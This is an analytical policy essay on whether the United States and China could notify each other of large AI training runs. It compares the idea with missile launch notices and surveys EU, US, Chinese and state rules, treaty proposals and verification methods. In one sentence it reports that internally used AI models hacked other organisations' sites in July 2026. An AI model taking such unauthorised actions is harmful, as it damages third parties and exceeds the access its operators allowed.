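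Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second. That is roughly the speed of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the company gets 40% of their full speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same chips would pass 10^25 operations in just under three days. The company has to reserve the chips and plan the run, so it can calculate this before it starts and could give notice. A foreign government would find the calculation harder, because satellite pictures may show the data centre but not how many of its chips are working on one model or for how long.

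The number of operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could check each other's compliance, acknowledges that much of the danger may come from training an existing model further or from running it. Better algorithms will also let developers build dangerous models with less computation, so a threshold that catches the most capable models today could miss equally capable ones a few years later.

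### The European notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. European Commission guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant impact on the EU market. The provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*).

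The second condition can make the notice due much earlier. A company that plans the 29-day run above knows from the start that it will pass 10^25, so its two weeks begin no later than the first day of training and probably earlier. The preamble to the Act notes that providers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold. But if a company planned a smaller run and then extended it, the Commission might hear only after the run was over.

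The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The provider may also argue in it that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. Article 52 does not require the provider to give the location of the data centre or the date training began, which are the nearest equivalents of the launch area and launch date in a missile notice.

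The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS (2026), a Slovenian regulator. The duty to notify still seems to apply. Your AI Reference (2026), an anonymous website and so a weak source, reported before the final vote that the amendments did not change the core duties of general-purpose model providers. It also said penalties would apply to those providers from 2 August 2026.

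American and Chinese companies must also notify the Commission if they offer such models in Europe. The Act applies to providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm. A Chinese company might therefore have to tell the Commission about a training run in Inner Mongolia. This is the closest thing in current law to a cross-border notice, but it comes from a company that wants to sell something. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, and a model that a developer keeps in its own laboratory may never come under the Act.

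The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The US and Chinese governments can read the list, but it gives them no right to be told about a training run while it is under way.

### The American rule that lasted fifteen months

The United States briefly had a rule closer to advance notice. In October 2023 President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it from theft, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and how the model had performed in safety tests.

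The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a cluster of closely linked chips with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. The 100,000 chips in the example together have exactly that peak speed.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly and having them cover training planned for the following six months. It never finished the rule. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

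Congress has not replaced it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The government would presumably need to know about a model to block it, but perhaps only when the company was ready to release it.

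### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the revoked federal order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Later adjustments to a model count toward it, as well as the original training run. But a developer doesn't have to tell the state when it starts or finishes training. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53* explains that the law's duties focus on deployment.

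The developer must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and limits by the time it releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

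California might learn of a model before the public does, because the large developers must send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. If a company kept a powerful model for its own researchers and had assessed these risks, its summary would have to include that model. The summary would still come after the training, and it would cover risk rather than the size or timing of the run.

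New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to the privacy association IAPP. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Like California, New York will not require a notice when training starts.

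Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its main addition as a mandatory independent audit. An auditor might well learn about a company's large training runs, but would be checking whether the company had followed the law, usually long after the runs had ended.

### China's filing before release

China regulates AI services offered to the public, and its rule has no compute threshold. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies file through the regulator's provincial offices before launching the service.

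The file deals largely with content and typically includes the company's own security assessment, the sources of its training data, the keywords it blocks and the questions it used to test the model's answers. The measures exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a small public chatbot may need a filing while a much larger model that a company uses only internally does not. The company files after the main training because it needs a working model to test.

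This may change. Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation covering the "full life cycle of AI", according to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Taken literally, that would include training, though no published draft sets out a duty to report it. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a September 2026 policy document, added the risk that people lose control of AI systems. A regulator worried about that risk has more reason to ask about a model before its release than one worried mainly about banned content.

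### Proposals for rules between governments

Early work on confidence-building measures for AI paid little attention to training runs. In 2023 Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published the results of a workshop that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley. Their paper discussed six measures: crisis hotlines, sharing of incident reports, published descriptions of models, labels for AI-made content, joint testing and exercises, and sharing of data and evaluations. A government following all six could learn a lot about a finished model and still not be told that a rival had started training the next one.

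Later proposals deal with training directly, but most go well beyond requiring notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check and enforce AI agreements, compares eight of them. Four give thresholds: three whose first authors are Al Ramiah, Miotti and Aguirre, and a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The last column of the table shows how long the 100,000 chips in the example would take to reach the threshold for each ban.

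| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | None given | 10^25 | About 3 days |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^22 | 10^24 | About 7 hours |
| Miotti | 10^25 | 10^27 | About 9 months |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | About 9 months |

The thresholds in the draft treaty and European law differ by a factor of a thousand. The treaty would forbid runs that companies only have to report under European law, and some that are too small to require a report. It is meant to stop anyone from building a machine far more capable than people, so its thresholds must be below the size of run that might produce one by accident.

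Miotti would also limit a cluster's speed to 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20. A speed limit gives other governments time to react. A cluster running at Miotti's limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations. The example cluster would run at ten times Miotti's limit and right at Aguirre's.

The draft treaty has the most detailed procedure. A developer needs no approval for a training run below 10^22 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs explicit approval before it starts, and inspectors check that its code uses only techniques on an approved list. The treaty bans runs above 10^24, though its drafters allow for exceptions supervised by the treaty's technical body. It separately bans using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model.

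An application for approval would also serve as advance notice, but it would reveal far more than a launch notice does. Under the 1988 agreement, Moscow learns the date and rough location of an American test but cannot stop it, whereas inspectors under the draft treaty would read the developer's training code and could refuse permission. A rule modelled on launch notification could require only notice, perhaps just the developer's name, the start date and the planned number of operations, which is less than any of the four proposals in the table would require.

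The other four proposals in the survey focus on verification and do not set a specific threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers "large-scale" use of computing power, which it defines as thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips like those in the example, running for three months at 40% of full speed, would do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so the lower end of that definition is not far above the European threshold.

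That study describes six layers of checks. Some rely on security features inside the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. The checks are meant to work even against a state determined to cheat, without revealing its secrets. Much of the difficulty lies in identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that inspectors can test them. An agreement limited to notice could require less verification, because the other government would mainly need to know whether a large run had gone unannounced. But it would still need a way to tell a training run from other work in the same data centres, such as answering users' questions.

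### The dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026, China and the United States held what the Chinese commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met outside the trade talks, in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss AI risks.

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had made no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the meeting. Both governments then confirmed that they would set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

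*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would be "by November 2026". China's State Council kept the name AI and said "in November 2026". The quoted passages don't mention training runs, define an incident, identify who will run the channel or set a deadline for using it.

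The two governments would normally use an incident channel after something had gone wrong, such as an AI system attacking computers in the other country. They would give notice of a training run before any incident, and there might never be one. The same officials could handle both kinds of message, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow handle more than launch notices, but the two governments would have to agree on that separately. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on the visit, described China's one-page statement as light on details.

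Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. Thorbecke writes that AI safety talks were supposed to take place on the sidelines. China's official account included one line on the subject, which said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he had also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. He may therefore not have meant binding rules.

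The most specific claim came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described concerns how armed forces use AI, and would not require either country to tell the other what its companies are training.

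## Would the same obstacles meet a US–China notice of training runs?

Most of the same obstacles would probably arise, and some would be harder to overcome. A training run has no direction, so China could not limit its notices to certain headings, as it did for launches in its agreement with Russia. A notice would also reveal training runs that the other government can't easily detect. And the United States, which has asked China for launch notices for years, might itself refuse notices about AI.

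Two writers have proposed something close to such a notice. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggested that an agreement on AI incidents, modeled on the 1971 Accident Measures Agreement, could include a clause on major training runs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examined a stricter arrangement, under which neither country could carry out a run above a set size without declaring it in advance and accepting monitoring. Neither tested the idea against China's record on launch notices, so the conclusions below about how Beijing would react are inferences from that record unless attributed to a named author.

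### A launch and a training run compared

A launch notice helps keep a government from mistaking a launch for an attack, an error it could make within minutes. Nobody is likely to mistake a training run for an attack, since nothing leaves the data centre and the model may not be ready to use for months. The slower danger is that one government discovers late that the other has a far more capable model, or wrongly suspects that the other is about to get one and overreacts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most destabilising AI projects, and argues that more openness would lower the risk of sabotage or a pre-emptive attack.

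The closest AI counterpart to the Norwegian rocket of 1995 is an incident involving a model that already exists. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' sites. If one of those sites had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have learned from a call through the new incident channel whether the American government was behind the attack, but it could not have learned this from an earlier notice that OpenAI was training a large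 model.

A training run is also harder to detect from outside than a missile launch. American satellites detect a Chinese missile whether or not China announces it, and a notice helps the United States interpret what they have detected. Satellites can find a large data centre too, but they can't show that a particular run has begun inside it, so the other side would often first learn of the run from the notice. That makes the notice more useful to receive than a launch notice, but it is also harder to check and reveals more about the sender's activities.

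Because a missile flies in a particular direction, China and Russia could limit their duty to notify each other to launches in half of all compass directions. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a list of purposes, so that a government had to announce a model meant for cyber operations but not one meant for office work. But a general-purpose model can do both. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the example of one model that writes a legal brief in the morning and drafts a phishing campaign at noon.

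Armed forces test missiles, so a defence ministry can order an officer to send a notice. Companies train most of the largest AI models, so each government would first have to make them report their plans. Neither American federal law nor China's filing rule now requires this. Each government would then need an office to pass the reports on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found several American agencies competing to lead on evaluating AI models. In China, it found at least eight ministries, agencies and other bodies with a stake in the subject, but none clearly in charge.

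A launch also has a more obvious beginning than a training run. AI developers run trials, stop when something breaks, resume from a saved copy and later train the finished model further. After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models and then largely restarted. An agreement would have to define in advance when a run starts and whether each restart needs a new notice, because otherwise a government could always say that a run had not started.

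### How China's objections would carry over

Cueing was one of the better explanations of China's caution about launch notification, and it would apply strongly to training runs. Foreign spies could use a notice with dates to estimate roughly when a finished model would exist and be worth stealing, and saboteurs could use it to work out when an interruption would do the most damage.

Export controls are probably the bigger worry. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese notice of a very large run would raise the question of where the chips came from. Dodge and Hochberg want controls strict enough to reach chips already in use. The Institute for Progress, an American research group, is more supportive of talks and wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of checking an agreement. But it also recommends closing gaps in the chip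 controls and collecting more intelligence on foreign AI development. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued AI safety talks for what they reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, and a Chinese official could cite that as a reason to disclose little.

Even brief notices could reveal a good deal over time. Daley warns that a series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs its large experiments. A rival could also store the reports and use better AI to work out more from them years later.

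China's smaller arsenal does little to explain why it has no launch notification agreement with the United States, because China signed one with Russia in 2009 even though Russia's arsenal was also larger. Its smaller supply of chips could matter more for an agreement on training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to China. A run on 100,000 chips would occupy about 9% of China's supply. A year of notices could therefore show fairly well how much of its computing power China was using for its largest models, whereas notice of one missile test shows almost nothing about the size of an arsenal. The count is incomplete, since many other chips have no known owner and some of those may be in China.

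Being behind also gives China a reason to want notices. Daley thinks the country that is behind might welcome advance warning, because warning reduces the leader's advantage. Dodge and Hochberg agree that China wants international controls partly because it trails in models and chips, though they believe it intends to cheat.

Disputes over Taiwan have disrupted AI talks less than nuclear ones. China went ahead with the AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024 while it was declining further nuclear talks. But Taiwan is closely connected to AI, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips. A serious dispute over the island could easily stop meetings about training runs, as earlier disputes stopped meetings about missiles.

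Beijing's demand that trust come first has some American support on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular technical exchanges and leaving limits on models until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. The Center for American Progress argues that the governments need only recognise a common danger. The 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow supports the Center's view.

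China may have set out conditions of its own. Before the talks of September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post calling for a distinction between security threats and technological competition. CCTV also said that the United States must first show that any rules work when applied to its own companies. The Center for American Progress treats the post as a signal from the government. A duty to announce every large training run would fit the second condition fairly well but not the first, because most large runs are part of ordinary commercial competition.

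### Where the United States would hold back

Washington had little to lose by asking for launch notices, since it already sent them to Russia. The country leading in AI would give away more by sharing notice of its training runs. Daley argues that if a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive to accept monitoring that would weaken it. A government could refuse even if it were unsure of gaining such an advantage, as long as it thought the chance was worth protecting.

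American officials already talk about AI as a competition with China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 8 September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Congress might see a notice of training runs as help for a competitor, even though it would not pause anything.

American companies that believe Chinese rivals are copying their models will not want Beijing to receive their training schedules. White House officials have accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the difficulties facing even a system for reporting incidents. Beijing might also learn more from the notices than Washington would, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights,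 which outsiders can study after release, while the leading American companies keep theirs secret.

Dodge and Hochberg add a legal objection. They expect that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Their examples are Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and a poor Soviet record on arms treaties. Those examples are weaker evidence against a notice rule than against a limit on weapons, because a government that breaks a notice rule gains only secrecy. The 1988 agreement on launch notices, which they do not discuss, has outlasted most of the treaties that limited American and Russian weapons. But both countries could detect each other's missiles anyway, so secrecy about a training run would be worth more than secrecy about a launch.

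### A draft clause

Nobody seems to have published a text for a simple agreement between the two governments to notify each other of training runs. The illustrative version below follows the 2009 agreement as closely as the subject allows.

| Term | 2009 agreement | Draft clause for training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Missiles with a range over 2,000 km on listed headings; all space launches | Runs planned to use more than 10^25 operations, including later training of the same model, in either country or by its companies abroad |
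| Notice before | 24 hours to 30 days | 14 to 60 days; within 7 days of a decision to extend a smaller run past the threshold |
| Report after | Within 48 hours | Within 14 days after the run ends or the developer abandons it |
| Contents | Category of rocket, launch area, date and time, with extra details for some launches | Developer, expected start and end dates, and size within a factor of ten |
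| Secrecy | No sharing with third parties | No sharing with third parties and no use in enforcing export controls |
| Right to withhold | Probably two missile launches a year | Advance notice of one run a year, with the later report still due |
| Meeting | At least once a year | Every six months, with a review of the threshold |

The threshold determines which surprises the clause could prevent. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. A threshold of 10^26, as in California, would have excluded both. The lower European threshold would have covered them but not the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, and R1's release helped cut Nvidia's market value by about $589 billion in one day in January 2025. One of the Chinese AI releases that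 most startled Americans would therefore have needed no notice under either threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also have covered a great many runs of no interest to either government.

The notice has to come before the run because some runs are short. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations in three days, so the other government might not read a notice sent at the start until the model was finished. Some stricter proposals require more than two weeks. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, an article of a draft treaty, an international authority would have 30 days to review a planned run, and its silence would count as approval. With a US–China notice, the run would not need the other government's approval, but that government could use the two weeks to prepare questions or strengthen its cyber defences.

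The notice gives only a range for the size of a run, because anyone who knows the exact size and length can estimate how many chips it uses. If the notice gave 10^26 operations over 29 days, a reader who assumed chips like those in the example would estimate 100,000 chips. If it gave only "between 10^25 and 10^26", the estimate could be anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000. The range partly conceals China's chip supply, but it also lets a developer describe an unusually large run as an ordinary one.

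The ban on using notices to enforce export controls addresses the Chinese objection most directly, but it is the weakest promise in the clause. An American official who learned of a surprisingly large Chinese run could look for smuggled chips and say the tip came from somewhere else. China could not prove otherwise, so it would have to trust the United States or insist that notices go to a small joint office like the technical secretariat Daley proposes.

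The right to withhold notice would do more harm in an agreement on training runs than in the 2009 agreement. A country carries out many missile tests but may start only a few frontier training runs a year, so one exemption could cover the run that matters most. That is why the clause exempts only the advance notice and still requires a report afterwards. That report would provide information but not a warning, as Daley says of checks that work only after a model has been trained and copied.

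A developer who wanted to avoid sending a notice could split a training run among sites or stages. This would still breach the clause, which counts all the training of one model wherever it happens, but the breach would be harder to find. Rahman modelled runs spread over many small sites and concluded that they could exceed every existing or proposed threshold, though they would cost more, and the extra cost would rise steeply for the largest models. The largest published run of this kind used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twentieth of the draft threshold, so the conclusion for larger runs depends on extrapolation. Rahman expects chip registries, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work to catch more of these runs than monitoring internet traffic would.

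An agreement to give notice of training runs would not cover computing done after training. A developer can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and Daley points out that this can add new abilities without a new training run. The two governments could lower the threshold at their meetings as algorithms improved, but they would always be responding to models that already existed.

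The meetings might be the most useful part, if both sides attended. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum based on the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both governments see some practical value in them.

### How could either country check a notice?

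Each country would need to check whether the other's announced training runs match their descriptions, and whether the other has done a large run without announcing it. The second check is more important for a notice agreement and is harder to do.

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 of those chips would take 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and more than nine months to reach 10^26. Satellites should therefore find almost any single site that could reach 10^26 operations in less than nine months, but they could miss a site that reaches 10^25 in about a month. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so sites too small to detect will be able to reach both thresholds sooner.

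Chip records can narrow the search. Epoch AI used sales figures, permits, company documents and satellite images to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner, but it identified the buildings for only about 15% of them. That was a public effort aimed at large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre could then account for its chips by logging their work, letting the other side verify parts of the log, and showing that the remaining chip-hours were too few for an undeclared run. One way to verify a log is to repeat some of the recorded work at a data centre that both countries trust, which the study calls "a tall order". Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but most of the other methods need years of development.

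A power meter may be a simpler way to tell training from other work. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. The method needs only two readings a second, from a meter that inspectors could clamp around an incoming cable. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

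They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale trials, training an equally good model in disguise took roughly two to four times as much computation. However, the evidence comes from simulated power data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. The operator also has to let somebody install the meter, so the method helps only at sites the other government already knows about.

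Any visit or instrument could reveal more than it is meant to check. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that inspectors sent to count chips might also learn what security systems protect the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says that states may have to disclose where their data centres are, though it judges that nuclear negotiators managed comparable problems and that preparation would help. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests keeping the clusters that train the most advanced models separate from those that run AI for the armed forces, as a precaution.

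Daley is less hopeful, because the problems make one another worse. A country worried about spying restricts access, the restriction leaves doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

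A notice agreement could work with less checking than a ban, since a missed notice does less harm than a forbidden weapon. The history of arms control gives some support for starting with notice. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 by how strongly they check compliance. The START treaty of 1991 scored about 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19, and political conditions explained such differences better than the danger of the weapons did. The paper concludes that reporting duties could transfer to AI, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to obtain. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they relied on their own judgment in extending the results from weapons to AI.

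### A cheap first step, or a spur to the race?

Supporters can argue that a notice stops no research and requires no agreement about what makes a model dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) accepts that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommends confidence-building measures in the meantime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists each country being able to see the other's progress as one of the main conditions for stability if both threaten sabotage. Sending notices would also force each government to find out what its own companies were training, which might be worth doing even if the other side's notices were poor.

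Notices of training runs would be more burdensome than launch notices, because they would require new laws and a new office and would disclose commercial secrets. The recipient would also learn less about the danger. A missile's range and heading show roughly what it could hit, while the number of operations used in training shows only approximately what a model might be able to do. Dodge and Hochberg go further and call it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count. They want the United States to keep its lead by moving as fast as possible and denying China chips.

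A notice could even speed up the AI race. If China announced a run ten times larger than any before it, American companies would have a new argument for building more data centres, and their government might feel obliged to help. Secrecy can have the same effect, because governments that know little about a rival tend to assume that it is moving quickly. Companies also announce many of their largest data centres, so a confidential notice might add little pressure, though nobody has measured the effect.

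The risk is greatest if both governments believe a short lead would decide the contest for good. By Daley's reasoning, the country in the lead would then refuse to sign, so the two countries would probably have an agreement only when notices were less dangerous. But beliefs about AI can change faster than a treaty, and a government that signed while it expected a long competition might stop sending notices once it thought it was about to win.

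If Washington and Beijing want to get used to warning each other about AI, incidents are a better place to start than training runs. An incident could force a decision within minutes, as a missile can, and reporting one would not have to reveal a company's plans for its next model. The two governments have already agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Whether they use it would be better evidence of whether notices of training runs could work than anything in the history of missile launches.
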